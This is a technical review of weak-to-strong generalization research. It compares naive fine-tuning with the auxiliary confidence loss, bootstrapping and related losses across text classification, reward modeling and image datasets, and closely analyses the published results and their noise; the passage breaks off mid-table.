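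This is suggestive, but the failure of a few methods cannot show that there is nothing left to find. The remaining gap to the strong ceiling is also inconclusive, since training on correct labels may improve a model by bringing out knowledge it already had or by adding new knowledge.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) provides more direct evidence from 15 text datasets and 12 pairs of models, with supervisors of roughly 1.5 to 3 billion parameters and students of 7 to 9 billion. Its training settings largely follow EleutherAI's. Every student trained with the confidence loss, so there is no naive baseline to show whether the loss helped, but the results show how much the students still missed.

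Depending on the model pair, the weak-to-strong student was right on 68% to 77% of the test examples that its supervisor got wrong but the strong model got right after training on correct labels. Some of the student's errors are noise, since retraining a model on a different random half of the data changed about 11% of its predictions. Even so, the figures suggest that training with the confidence loss did not recover all of the strong model's knowledge.

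These results may overstate how well weak-to-strong training works, because the researchers discarded three small supervisors. On some tasks, training on those supervisors' labels had left the student less accurate than it was with only a new output layer. One of the three was Qwen2.5 0.5B, the same size as EleutherAI's supervisor.

The preference-data experiment in Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* is also a reason not to extend EleutherAI's suggestion beyond its own tasks. Researchers spent a week tuning four methods by hand and reached a PGR of only 0.23. Anthropic lists the methods as training on all weak labels, training on the confident ones, eliciting answers without labels, and training the student to write critiques that help its supervisor. The confidence loss was not among them, so the experiment doesn't show whether it would have done better.

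## Why does the confidence loss help on some text datasets and hurt on others?

In the published results, the best predictor of whether the confidence loss helps is how well the student does without it. The loss usually adds further improvement when naive fine-tuning already takes the student clearly past its supervisor, and otherwise does little or causes harm. Its effect can also vary within a dataset. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, the same student lost accuracy with one supervisor and gained with another. The reasons are still mostly conjecture because the experiments lack the measurements needed to distinguish between the possible explanations.

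### The BoolQ reversal

Lang and colleagues trained Qwen-14B on labels from GPT-2 and, separately, on labels from Qwen-1.8B. Besides BoolQ, they used SciQ and CosmosQA, a set of commonsense questions about short narratives. On those two datasets, the model judges whether a proposed answer is correct. They ran OpenAI's released code with its default settings, and they give 0.5 as the usual value of α.

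| Dataset | Supervisor | PGR, naive | PGR, confidence loss | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ | GPT-2 | 46.0% | 61.0% | +4.3 |
| SciQ | Qwen-1.8B | 44.8% | 59.4% | +1.4 |
| BoolQ | GPT-2 | 3.9% | −10.8% | −3.7 |
| BoolQ | Qwen-1.8B | 17.6% | 32.9% | +1.7 |
| CosmosQA | GPT-2 | 21.4% | 27.5% | +1.4 |
| CosmosQA | Qwen-1.8B | 21.2% | 20.9% | 0.0 |

On BoolQ, the confidence loss lowered PGR by about 15 points with GPT-2 and raised it by about 15 with Qwen-1.8B. In accuracy, the drop was more than twice as large as the gain, because GPT-2 is 25 points below the ceiling and Qwen-1.8B is only 11 points below.

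Lang and colleagues report one score per setting, with no error bars and no mention of repeated seeds. For a rough estimate of the noise, we can use results from Cui, Zhang and colleagues in *Bayesian WeakS-to-Strong from Text Classification to Generation*. They trained a Qwen-7B student on SciQ and CosmosQA with three seeds per setting, and the standard deviation of its accuracy was typically about 0.8 points. The difference between two single runs would then have a standard deviation of about 1.1 points. If the noise is similar here, the two largest changes in the table, both with GPT-2, are probably real, while the other four could easily be chance. So there is decent evidence that the loss hurt on BoolQ with GPT-2, but only weak evidence that it helped with Qwen-1.8B. Cui and colleagues did not test BoolQ, where the noise may be larger.

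Burns and colleagues found that the loss helped most when the student was much larger than its supervisor. If compute grows with the square of model size, the student, Qwen-14B, used about 13,000 times the compute of GPT-2 but only about 60 times that of Qwen-1.8B. Consistent with the original finding, the loss added more accuracy on SciQ and CosmosQA with GPT-2 as the supervisor than with Qwen-1.8B. The BoolQ result contradicts that finding, because the loss hurt when GPT-2 was the supervisor.

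The same three researchers had tested a smaller gap between supervisor and student in *Debate Helps Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), with Qwen-7B supervising Qwen-14B. The confidence loss changed accuracy by −0.1 points on SciQ, +0.2 on BoolQ and −0.3 on CosmosQA, again without error bars. They write that confidence losses generally give "a modest boost", but theirs raised accuracy on only one of four datasets. They suggest that the small gap between the models may have limited the loss's effect, which fits the original finding better.

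The fourth dataset, Anthropic's human-preference data, is uninformative here. The strong ceiling was 50.8%, about the same as guessing between two answers, so there was almost nothing for any technique to recover.

### Weak-label accuracy

The accuracy of the weak labels does not fully explain the difference. On BoolQ, the loss helped with Qwen-1.8B's labels, which were 78.9% accurate, but not with GPT-2's, which were 64.9% accurate. Yet GPT-2's labels were no more accurate on SciQ (64.7%), where the loss produced its largest gain, and only slightly more accurate on CosmosQA (67.2%).

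The student's ability doesn't explain the difference either. With correct labels, Qwen-14B reached 89.9% on BoolQ and 89.7% on CosmosQA, yet with GPT-2 as the supervisor, the loss hurt on BoolQ and helped on CosmosQA.

Cui and colleagues provide a cleaner test, because two of their supervisors, GPT2-Large and OPT-1.3B, had the same accuracy on CosmosQA (64.2%). The confidence loss barely changed the student's accuracy with GPT2-Large's labels (65.2% without the loss, 65.1% with it), but raised it from 68.7% to 70.4% with OPT-1.3B's labels. The gain was larger with Pythia-1.4B's labels, from 68.5% to 73.1%, although that supervisor was only about a point more accurate than the other two.

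These accuracies come from repeated runs, so it seems fairly safe to conclude that weak-label accuracy alone does not determine whether the loss helps.

### The student's lead over its supervisor

The naive students beat the weak models by different margins. On CosmosQA, the naive student beat GPT2-Large by 1.0 point, OPT-1.3B by 4.5 and Pythia-1.4B by 3.1. Qwen-14B beat GPT-2 by 13.2 points on SciQ but by only 1.0 on BoolQ.

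The three papers contain 18 comparisons of the confidence loss with naive fine-tuning on single-supervisor classification tasks. The results split clearly when sorted by the naive student's lead.

| Naive student's lead over its supervisor | Comparisons | Loss raised accuracy | Average change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 points or more | 10 | 10 | +2.3 |
| Less than 3 points | 8 | 2 | −0.3 |

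The split makes sense because a student barely better than its supervisor is right in only about half of their disagreements. If Qwen-14B and GPT-2 disagree on 20% of BoolQ questions, a one-point lead means the student is right on 10.5% of the questions, the supervisor on 9.5%. If they disagree on 25% of SciQ questions, a 13.2-point lead means the student is right on 19.1% and the supervisor on 5.9%.

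Noise in the naive scores is unlikely to have created the pattern. When a naive student scores too low by chance, its lead looks smaller and the confidence loss seems to help more than it does, which would produce the opposite relationship.

The 3-point cutoff is more questionable because it was chosen after looking at the results. Seven of the ten comparisons with a large lead use SciQ, so the table could partly reflect something about that dataset. CosmosQA provides some evidence that the pattern isn't limited to SciQ, since the loss raised accuracy in all three CosmosQA comparisons with a lead above 3 points and in none of the three with a smaller lead.

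It is less clear whether the pattern extends beyond classification. Cui and colleagues also trained Llama-2-7B on slot filling, where the model extracts details such as times and names from requests to a home assistant. The confidence loss lowered the mean score with four of the five supervisors, including one that the naive student had beaten by 3.9 points. Most of these changes were within the variation between seeds, so they are weak evidence either way.

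The loss lowered EleutherAI's scores on five datasets, and small leads might also explain some of these drops. However, someone with only weak labels could not calculate the lead, because it depends on the correct answers.

### Trusting the student too early

The lead at the end of naive training is only a proxy for how often the student is right when the loss begins to reinforce its answers. That could happen early, since α jumps to 0.5 after only 10% of training in the released code.

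On SciQ, the student sees few examples before the jump. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025), which follows the original setup, lists 5,838 SciQ examples for training the student. With the settings Lang and colleagues used, two passes in batches of 32, training would take about 365 steps. The student would therefore see fewer than 1,200 examples before its own rounded prediction made up half of the target.

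A student that learns slowly might still be close to guessing at that point, and the loss would then reinforce its guesses. This is plausible for BoolQ with GPT-2, where even a full run of naive training took the student only one point above its supervisor. But it is conjecture, because Lang and colleagues report no accuracy during training. They could test it by recording the student's accuracy when α jumps, or by lengthening the warm-up on BoolQ, which should reduce the harm if it came from relying on the student's predictions too early.

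### Errors that are easy to copy

Another possibility is that the student easily learns GPT-2's mistakes on BoolQ. In Burns and colleagues' experiments with artificial labels, naive students generalized worse when the errors were easier to imitate, although the confidence loss could still help. The naive result on BoolQ fits this explanation, since the student's accuracy was very close to GPT-2's even though the ceiling was 25 points higher.

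Easily copied errors could explain a small benefit from the confidence loss, but they cannot explain the harm. A student that copied its GPT-2 supervisor perfectly would score 64.9%, whereas the student trained with the loss scored 62.2%. It must therefore have disagreed with the supervisor and been wrong in most of those disagreements.

It is also unclear whether GPT-2's errors were easier to copy. The loss did better on BoolQ with the Qwen supervisor, even though one might expect a Qwen student to copy another Qwen model's errors more easily than GPT-2's.

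Equally accurate supervisors could still have given different results on CosmosQA because they made different errors. Cui and colleagues found that their classification supervisors agreed on only about 75% of test examples, so models of similar accuracy make partly different mistakes. They did not measure how easily the student copied each supervisor's errors. Measuring how often the student agreed with each supervisor on the examples that supervisor got wrong would show whether copying was the cause.

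### Other losses on BoolQ

Lang and colleagues ran four other losses, which help show whether the dataset or the confidence loss is at fault. The *product loss* multiplies the two models' probabilities to set its target. The *adaptive loss*, developed for image models, varies the balance between the weak label and the student's own answer from example to example. The other two, reverse KL and Jensen–Shannon, measure the distance between the student's prediction and the weak label in different ways. Both distances are smallest when the student matches the weak label exactly, so neither loss sets a target based on the student's own answer. *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice* (2025) tests reverse KL on preference data.

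| Loss on BoolQ | Accuracy, GPT-2 supervisor (64.9%) | Accuracy, Qwen-1.8B supervisor (78.9%) |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | 65.9% | 80.9% |
| Confidence | 62.2% | 82.5% |
| Product | 61.0% | 82.5% |
| Adaptive | 62.8% | 81.8% |
| Reverse KL | 66.3% | 82.6% |
| Jensen–Shannon | 65.8% | 83.3% |

With GPT-2's labels, all three losses that put the student's own predictions into the target left the student less accurate than its supervisor. Reverse KL and Jensen–Shannon did about as well as naive fine-tuning. The harm therefore seems to come from combining poor labels with the student's own predictions, rather than from BoolQ alone or the exact formula of the confidence loss. A single unlucky run is also a less likely explanation, because accuracy fell similarly with all three losses.

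With Qwen-1.8B's labels, all five alternatives beat naive fine-tuning by 0.9 to 2.5 points. This could be a real benefit, but all five comparisons use the same naive fine-tuning run. If that run happened to score low, every alternative would look better than it is.

The choice of loss matters on the other datasets too. On SciQ with GPT-2, the adaptive loss lowered accuracy by 3.9 points, while the confidence loss raised it by 4.3. On CosmosQA with Qwen-1.8B, the confidence loss made no difference, but the product loss added 1.6 points and reverse KL added 1.1, so the student could still improve.

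The product loss always pushes the student towards the answer its supervisor rates most likely, yet it did worst of all on BoolQ with GPT-2. The student's tendency to keep its own wrong answers therefore cannot be the whole explanation.

### An uneven split of answers

BoolQ may also differ from the other two datasets in how often each answer is correct. In the public version, about 62% of the answers are "yes". Lang and colleagues describe balancing the answers only for multiple-choice datasets, and BoolQ isn't one. If they left it unbalanced, a model that always answered "yes" would score about 62%, barely below GPT-2's 64.9%. On SciQ, which they did balance, guessing scores 50%, so nearly the same accuracy would reflect much more knowledge of the task.

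This would explain why GPT-2's labels were much less useful on BoolQ than you would expect from their accuracy. It also fits the scores of the three losses that failed, which were all between 61.0% and 62.8%, close to what always answering "yes" would score.

The product loss could produce such a score. If GPT-2 leaned slightly towards "yes" on most questions, the loss would keep pushing the student towards "yes" until the student gave that answer to nearly everything.

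The confidence loss would fail differently. With weak labels averaging 0.62, the released code would round about 38% of the student's predictions to "no", even if the student could barely separate the "no" questions from the "yes" questions. A student that chose that 38% at random would score only 53%. A student trained with this loss could therefore get better at separating the two kinds of question and still score lower than a model that nearly always answers "yes".

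All of this is conjecture, because it depends on whether the BoolQ data were unbalanced, but it would be easy to check. The share of "yes" answers from each student would show whether it had collapsed towards one answer, and ROC AUC would show whether the student had become worse at ranking the questions or had only put the threshold between "yes" and "no" in a bad place.

### Using the student's answers selectively

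Lang and colleagues' remedy is to train the student on its own answers only where it probably knows the answer. They check Qwen-14B's answers to questions from ARC, another science dataset, and use the results to train the model to estimate P(IK) (for "I know"), the probability that it will answer a question correctly. On the target task, they label a question with the student's own answer if its P(IK) is above 0.8. For every other question, the new label is 90% the original weak label and 10% a weighted average of the labels in the batch, with more weight on similar questions.

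On BoolQ with GPT-2, this method reached 68.6% accuracy, a PGR of 15%, compared with −11% for the confidence loss. This method had the highest accuracy in all six settings, although on BoolQ with Qwen-1.8B it beat Jensen–Shannon by only 0.06 points.

The comparison is not entirely fair, because the method uses correct labels from ARC and the other losses do not. In a useful check on this, with Qwen-1.8B as supervisor, Lang and colleagues trained the student to predict P(IK) but did not use the predictions to choose labels.

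| Gain over naive fine-tuning (points) | SciQ | BoolQ | CosmosQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(IK) training without choosing labels | 1.9 | 1.7 | 0.9 |
| Full method | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

Most of the gain on SciQ and BoolQ may come from the extra training on ARC. Selecting and adjusting labels seems to account for most of the gain only on CosmosQA.

The method also depends on the classifier working on tasks for which nobody has correct labels. When the classifier was trained only on ARC, its ROC AUC for predicting whether the student would be right was 0.89 on SciQ, 0.79 on BoolQ and 0.80 on CosmosQA. On the mathematics problems of GSM8K, it was 0.48, slightly worse than chance. Lang and colleagues describe the transfer as decent, which is reasonable for the reading and science questions but not for GSM8K. That failure matters more for the intended use, where people would rely on the classifier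 because the problems are too hard for them to check.

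## Does the confidence loss improve reward models?

There is little evidence that the confidence loss improves reward models. Two studies provide 18 numerical comparisons with naive fine-tuning on preference data. The confidence loss raised accuracy in ten and lowered it in eight. Most of the gains were well under a percentage point, and the three largest changes were all declines. The largest student had 8 billion parameters, so the loss might still help at GPT-4's scale, where it did best on text tasks.

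### Why reward modeling is harder

A reward model gives each response a score. The predicted probability that people prefer response A to response B is p = σ(score of A − score of B), where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The correct labels are people's choices, and people often disagree or choose carelessly.

If 20% of the human labels in a test set are wrong at random, a model that picks the better response with probability q scores 0.2 + 0.6q, so each point of real improvement adds only 0.6 points of measured accuracy. This makes gains harder to detect, but it also shrinks the gap between supervisor and ceiling by the same factor, so PGR stays the same on average. Random errors in the test labels therefore can't explain why naive fine-tuning recovered only about 10% of the gap in 2023. Burns and colleagues list the difference between their text and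 reward-modeling results as an open question.

A low naive PGR is a bad sign for the confidence loss, which can add little when the student is barely better than its supervisor.

Burns and colleagues instead improved reward models with *generative fine-tuning*. Before training the student on weak labels, they trained it to predict the conversations and all the candidate responses, ignoring which ones people preferred. They hoped this would make the qualities that matter for the task more prominent in the model's internal representations. The extra training raised PGR by about 10 to 20 points, even though they also gave it to the ceiling model. When they added early stopping on the true labels, which isn't possible in practice, PGR reached 30–40%.

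The extra text includes the responses that people rated worst, so it should not reveal the ratings. But some responses may have come from people or stronger models, and Burns and colleagues acknowledge that these could leak useful information to the student. They suggest avoiding this by collecting responses only from weaker models.

### Rounding a preference

On text, the confidence loss rounds half of the student's predictions in each batch to "yes", which keeps the student from drifting towards one answer. A reward model that scores each response separately cannot learn to always prefer the first response, because swapping the two responses changes the predicted probability that the first is better from p to 1 − p. A fixed threshold of 0.5 should therefore work.

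The half-and-half rule can even hurt training here. Many preference datasets list the preferred response first. If the training code keeps that order, the correct label is always 1, and the rule rounds half of the student's predictions in every batch to the wrong answer, however good the student is. Shuffling the order within each pair would prevent this.

This could affect *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice*, which describes each example as a prompt followed by the chosen response and then the rejected one. It mentions a rounding threshold, but not how the researchers set it. If they used the half-and-half rule without shuffling, the low α of 0.2 would have limited the damage. On a wrongly rounded example, a weak label of 0.9 would give a target of 0.72, which still favours the right response.

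### Results with GPT-2

The paper uses two preference datasets: CAI-Harmless, where the better response is the less harmful one, and single-turn conversations about helpfulness from HH-RLHF. Each dataset has 4,000 pairs with correct labels, 4,000 for weak labels and 4,000 for testing. The researchers trained GPT-2 models of about 0.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and Pythia models of 0.07 to 1 billion, with three runs per setting. They tested the confidence loss only with GPT-2 on CAI-Harmless.

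They conclude that the loss "slightly enhances" the student. They show the accuracies only in bar charts, and they plot naive fine-tuning and the confidence loss in separate figures, so it is hard to judge whether the improvement is larger than the variation between runs.

The test also used a weak form of the loss, with α = 0.2, because the researchers expected the loss to be unstable in batches of 16. At that α, the student's prediction can outweigh the supervisor's only when the supervisor's probability is close to 0.5. This is probably rare on CAI-Harmless, where the supervisors tend to be confident.

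Three of the same researchers give exact figures in a second paper, *On the Emergence of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2025; also titled *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*). It compares several losses on the same two preference datasets and on Amazon Polarity, a set of product reviews the model classifies as positive or negative. The last column shows results for their own *confidence-adaptive loss*, which treats a weak label differently when the supervisor is unsure.

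| Data | Supervisor → student | Naive | Confidence loss | Confidence-adaptive loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAI-Harmless | GPT-2 → GPT-2-Medium | 93.05% | 92.81% | 93.44% |
| CAI-Harmless | GPT-2 → GPT-2-Large | 93.88% | 94.51% | 94.78% |
| CAI-Harmless | GPT-2-Medium → GPT-2-Large | 95.47% | 95.40% | 95.62% |
| HH-RLHF | GPT-2 → GPT-2-Medium | 66.15% | 66.21% | 66.18% |
| HH-RLHF | GPT-2 → GPT-2-Large | 67.69% | 67.73% | 67.82% |
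| HH-RLHF | GPT-2-Medium → GPT-2-Large | 67.93% | 68.08% | 68.11% |
| Amazon Polarity | Qwen-1.8B → Qwen-7B | 95.50% | 95.80% | 96.50% |
| Amazon Polarity | Qwen-1.8B → Qwen-14B | 95.90% | 96.50% | 96.70% |
| Amazon Polarity | Qwen-7B → Qwen-14B | 96.40% | 96.90% | 97.10% |

On HH-RLHF, the confidence loss raised accuracy by 0.04 to 0.15 points, or about two to six of the 4,000 test pairs. On CAI-Harmless, it helped in one comparison and hurt slightly in two. Across all six preference comparisons, the average gain was 0.1 points. Xu and colleagues ran each setting three times, but their table has no error bars.

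Even this small gain probably overstates the loss's benefit. Xu and colleagues tried six versions of the loss, combining two maximum weights with three warm-up lengths, and reported the best. They describe two training sets and a test set but no validation set, so they probably chose the best version by its test score. If all six versions were equally good, the best would score about 1.3 standard deviations above their average by chance, so noise with a standard deviation of less than 0.1 points would be enough to produce the average gain.

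The confidence-adaptive loss, which is the best of four versions, has the same problem. Its average gain on preference data was 0.3 points. It would take more noise to produce this gain by luck, but 0.3 points of noise is quite plausible.

As written, the paper's warm-up formula also reverses the original design. The weight that rises from 0 is applied to the weak labels, so the student starts by training only on its own rounded guesses. This is probably a notation error, but if the code does the same, the results are not a fair test of the original loss.

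The confidence loss added more on Amazon Polarity, about 0.5 points on average. Student size could explain the difference, so it doesn't show that the loss suits text better than preferences. The Amazon students have 7 and 14 billion parameters, while the preference students have less than 1 billion, and Burns and colleagues found that the loss does slightly worse than naive fine-tuning for small students. The Amazon gains are also only three to six reviews out of 1,000. They appear to come from single runs, because all the accuracies in those rows are multiples of 0.1 points, and averages over three runs on 1,000 reviews usually would not be.

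### Reverse cross-entropy

Both papers mainly promote a different change to the loss. Ordinary, or forward, cross-entropy is

−w log f − (1 − w) log(1 − f)

where w is the weak label and f is the student's prediction. Reverse cross-entropy swaps their roles:

−f log w − (1 − f) log(1 − w)

Forward cross-entropy is smallest when the student's prediction f equals the weak label w. Reverse cross-entropy is linear in f, so it is smallest at 0 or 1, whichever is closer to w. With a weak label of 0.30, the reverse form pushes the student's prediction towards 0, which makes the student more confident than the supervisor.

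The reverse form also changes how strongly each example updates the student. Its gradient with respect to the student's logit is f(1 − f) · log((1 − w)/w), compared with f − w for the forward form.

| Weak label | Student's prediction | Push towards the weak label, forward | Push, reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| 0.30 | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.01 |
| 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.35 | 0.03 |

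Reverse cross-entropy barely changes a student's prediction when the student confidently disagrees with its supervisor or when the supervisor is nearly undecided. It therefore protects some of the student's disagreements, as the confidence loss does, but it never rewards them.

In *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice*, reverse cross-entropy matched or beat the forward form in 10 of 12 GPT-2 settings. The advantage was smaller with Pythia, where the reverse losses did better in 7 of 12 settings. The researchers suggest that Pythia supervisors make fewer of the errors that the reverse form filters out.

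Xu and colleagues also tested how well the two forms work when supervisors are unsure. They moved every weak label towards 0.5 until almost no confidence was left, without changing which answer it favoured. Accuracy fell quickly with forward cross-entropy but stayed about the same with the reverse form. This is useful for preference data, where supervisors are often unsure.

It is less clear whether the confidence term adds anything to reverse cross-entropy. *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice* finds that combining the two beats the original confidence loss, but it does not discuss how the combination compares with reverse cross-entropy alone, which is the relevant baseline. The formula suggests that the term has about the same power to overrule weak labels under forward and reverse cross-entropy. With α = 0.2 and a threshold of 0.5, a student that favours "yes"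 can overrule weak labels above 0.375 under the forward form and above about 0.378 under the reverse form.

Xu and colleagues' results suggest that the confidence term is unnecessary. On preference data, plain reverse cross-entropy beat the confidence loss in five comparisons and tied in the sixth, even though the confidence loss had six attempts. The average difference was only 0.13 points, which is weak evidence that reverse cross-entropy is better. But reverse cross-entropy has no α or warm-up to tune, which is an advantage when there are no correct labels to tune on.

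The confidence-adaptive loss in the earlier table uses reverse cross-entropy for the weak labels closest to 0.5 and forward cross-entropy for the rest. The reverse form has almost no effect on training for labels near 0.5, so the method nearly ignores the supervisor's least confident labels. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) applies a similar idea directly to training a chat model, giving more weight to preference pairs on which the supervisor is more confident. Both methods rely on the supervisor's confidence, whereas the auxiliary confidence loss relies on the student's own answers, so their success would not be evidence for the auxiliary loss.

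### Six datasets and larger models

The broadest test, by Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, had more negative results. They used three datasets about helpfulness and three about harmlessness. Llama-3.2-1B supervised Llama-3.1-8B, and Qwen3-1.7B supervised Qwen3-8B. They trained the models with LoRA and averaged accuracy over three seeds. They mainly studied how well reward models transfer to other datasets, but they also tested each student on new examples from the dataset it was trained on.

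The table shows how many points each model scored above its supervisor in those tests. The ceiling figures are calculated from the published gains and PGRs.

| Dataset | Llama ceiling | Llama naive | Llama confidence | Qwen ceiling | Qwen naive | Qwen confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 5.3 | 1.7 | −2.1 | 3.5 | −3.1 | −2.3 |
| Anthropic Helpful | 3.2 | 3.1 | 2.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1.7 |
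| UltraFeedback | 2.4 | 1.7 | 1.0 | 0.5 | −0.4 | −0.2 |
| Anthropic Harmless | 2.5 | 3.1 | 3.3 | 0.9 | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 3.4 | 4.9 | 5.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| RAIL | 1.9 | 1.0 | −1.3 | 2.7 | −0.5 | −0.8 |

The confidence loss beat naive fine-tuning in six settings and did worse in the other six. On average it lowered accuracy by 0.55 points. This is only weak evidence of harm, because the average change is about 1.3 standard errors below zero, based on the variation between settings. The average change was −1.3 points for Llama and +0.2 for Qwen.

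The individual changes are a little more informative. Cui and colleagues' runs on text had a standard deviation of about 0.8 points. If runs vary as much here, the difference between two three-seed averages has a standard error of about 0.65 points, so a change must exceed roughly 1.3 points to stand out from the noise. Three changes do, and all are declines. Llama fell 3.8 points on HelpSteer3 and 2.4 on RAIL, and Qwen fell 1.4 on Anthropic Harmless.

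In text classification, the confidence loss helped whenever the naive student beat its supervisor by at least 3 points. That pattern does not clearly carry over to reward models. Three of the Llama students beat their supervisors by that much, and the loss changed their accuracy by −0.9, +0.2 and +0.2 points, probably because they already roughly matched or passed the strong ceiling and had little left to recover.

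Among the Llama students, the one trained on HelpSteer3 had the most room for improvement, but the confidence loss harmed its performance the most. With naive fine-tuning, this student beat its supervisor by 1.7 points. Stopping training early based on validation data increased that lead to 2.5 points, and Le and colleagues' own method, which penalises the student for moving its internal representations far from those of the pretrained model, increased it to 3.6.

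### The low PGR of the ChatGPT data

These results are also evidence on whether reward modeling is always as hard as it was in 2023. On the ChatGPT data, naive PGR stayed near 10% regardless of the two models' sizes. The PGRs of Le and colleagues' naive students range from −89% to over 1,000%, with none between 0% and 30%.

Most of this spread comes from narrow gaps between the supervisor and the ceiling. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the Qwen ceiling is less than 0.1 points above the supervisor, so the confidence loss has a PGR of 1,538% for beating the supervisor by only 1.2 points. Dividing the total gain over all 12 settings by the total gap gives steadier figures of 54% for naive fine-tuning and 29% for the confidence loss. But the naive figure differs widely between the model families, at 84% for Llama and −16% for Qwen.

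Neither family reproduces the consistently low but positive PGR seen on the ChatGPT data. The closest open result is a PGR of 0.23, the best that Anthropic's hand-tuned methods achieved on public chat preferences, and it comes from a single pair of models.

Differences in the models might explain some of the discrepancy. Burns and colleagues started from models with pretraining only, while Le and colleagues used Llama models that Meta had already trained to follow instructions. Those models had been trained on many good responses before they received any weak labels, which could help in the same way as generative fine-tuning. The Qwen results show that such training is not enough by itself, since Qwen3-8B is also a chat model. Repeating the experiment with the pretrained-only versions of both families would help separate the effect of the data from that of the earlier training. It would also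 test the confidence loss more fairly, provided the ceiling is far enough above the supervisor for a gain to show.

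## Do the two techniques help in image classification and under distribution shift?

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, by Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues, provides the most direct evidence, comparing both techniques with naive training. On ordinary photographs, the confidence loss raised accuracy by 1.4 points and bootstrapping lowered it by 1.1. When the student's images came from a different source than the supervisor's training images, bootstrapping usually helped, while the confidence loss helped on some datasets and hurt on others. Neither technique recovered more than about 13% of the gap under such a shift.

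### What changes with images

Most image datasets have many possible answers, such as the 1,000 classes in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. The confidence loss therefore uses the student's most likely class as the student's own answer, because rounding half of a batch to "yes" only works for yes-or-no questions.

This makes the target more likely to favour the student's class over the supervisor's. It does so whenever the supervisor's probabilities for the two classes differ by less than α / (1 − α), which is 0.25 for α = 0.2. On a yes-or-no task, that happens only when the supervisor's probabilities are close to even. With 1,000 classes, a supervisor might give "wolf" a probability of 0.20 and "husky" 0.02. If the student predicts "husky", the target at α = 0.2 is 0.16 for "wolf" and 0.216 for "husky", so it favours "husky".

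When the student and its weak supervisor disagree, the student is also less certain to be right, because with many classes both can be wrong. Without the half-and-half rule, nothing in the loss stops the student from coming to predict a few classes too often.

Image researchers also tend to train less of the student. Many freeze the pretrained model and train only a new linear layer on its internal features. This layer usually starts with random weights, so the warm-up of α matters here too.

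### The 2023 baseline on ImageNet

Burns and colleagues used AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, to label ImageNet's validation images. They trained linear layers on 40,000 of these images and tested on the other 10,000. The students were two DINO models, which had learned from images without any labels, so they had not seen examples of people doing the task during pretraining, which was a worry in the text experiments.

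The weak supervisor, AlexNet, scored 56.6%. The larger student, DINO ViT-B/8, reached 64.2% against a ceiling of 74.9%, a PGR of 41.5%. The smaller one, DINO ResNet-50, reached 60.7% against a ceiling of 63.7%, a PGR of 57.8%. Burns and colleagues reported no results for the confidence loss or bootstrapping in this setting.

The naive baseline depends a good deal on how researchers train the linear layer. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (2025) reports a higher score for the ViT-B/8 student after replacing the single layer with a combination of 100 classification heads. Jeon and colleagues' naive student reached 66.8%, a PGR of 61%, even though their AlexNet supervisors were slightly less accurate than the original. Their PGR is almost 20 points above the 2023 naive result. The baseline also depends on the supervisor. In *Co-Supervised Learning*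 (2024), Liu and Alahi retrained AlexNet's final layer for different lengths of time and found that naive PGR fell steadily as the supervisor got worse.

### Both techniques under distribution shift

Distribution shift here means that the supervisor learned from one kind of data and then labels another. Jeon and colleagues used three datasets with natural shifts. iWildCam contains wildlife photographs from different camera locations, Camelyon17 contains tissue images from different hospitals, and FMoW contains satellite images from different periods. The student was trained and tested on the new kind of data, so only the supervisor handled data unlike its training data.

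AlexNet again supervised DINO ViT-B/8, and bootstrapping used DINO ResNet-50 as the intermediate model. The researchers tuned the settings of every method, including the baselines. The table gives average accuracy over ten runs, with the published PGR in parentheses. (These PGRs differ slightly from what the average accuracies would give.)

| Dataset | Supervisor | Naive | Confidence loss | Bootstrapping | Ceiling |
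|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam, shifted | 43.8% | 46.8% (4.2%) | 48.0% (6.5%) | 48.8% (8.1%) | 94.8% |
| Camelyon17, shifted | 66.9% | 67.8% (2.5%) | 68.9% (5.9%) | 70.8% (12.2%) | 97.9% |
| FMoW, shifted | 26.2% | 25.7% (−1.3%) | 24.8% (−4.0%) | 26.0% (−0.4%) | 59.7% |
| ImageNet, not shifted | 54.9% | 66.8% (61.0%) | 68.3% (68.1%) | 65.7% (55.4%) | 74.5% |

The confidence loss fell below naive training on FMoW, and bootstrapping fell below it on ImageNet.

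The ImageNet differences are far larger than the noise, since accuracy varied by only about 0.1 points between runs. On the shifted datasets, the standard deviations were 1.4 to 2.7 points, so the difference between two ten-run averages has a standard error of roughly 0.6 to 1.1 points. The confidence loss's three changes on these datasets are all within 1.5 standard errors of zero. Bootstrapping's gains on iWildCam and Camelyon17 are more convincing, at 2.3 and 2.7 standard errors.

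The confidence loss worked best where the naive student clearly outperformed its supervisor, as it did on text. The naive student led by 12 points on ImageNet, but on FMoW it was slightly worse than its supervisor, AlexNet.

Bootstrapping probably failed on ImageNet because of the intermediate model, ResNet-50. Its ceiling is only about 64%, lower than what the ViT student achieves by learning from AlexNet directly. Even so, its labels were probably more accurate than AlexNet's, since the ResNet-50 student reached about 62% in Jeon and colleagues' repeat of the 2023 experiment. So the ViT student seems to have done worse with more accurate labels. ResNet-50 and the ViT are both DINO models and may have similar features, which would make ResNet-50's mistakes easier for the ViT to copy. ResNet-50 also labelled the same images it had trained on, so it may have repeated more of AlexNet's errors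 than it would have on new images.

Jeon and colleagues repeated the distribution-shift experiments with two other groups of supervisors. One group mixed three architectures (AlexNet, ResNet-18 and SqueezeNet), and the other consisted of AlexNets trained on data from different locations, hospitals or periods. The table shows the change in accuracy, in points, relative to naive training.

| Supervisors | Technique | iWildCam | Camelyon17 | FMoW |
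|---|---|---|---|---|
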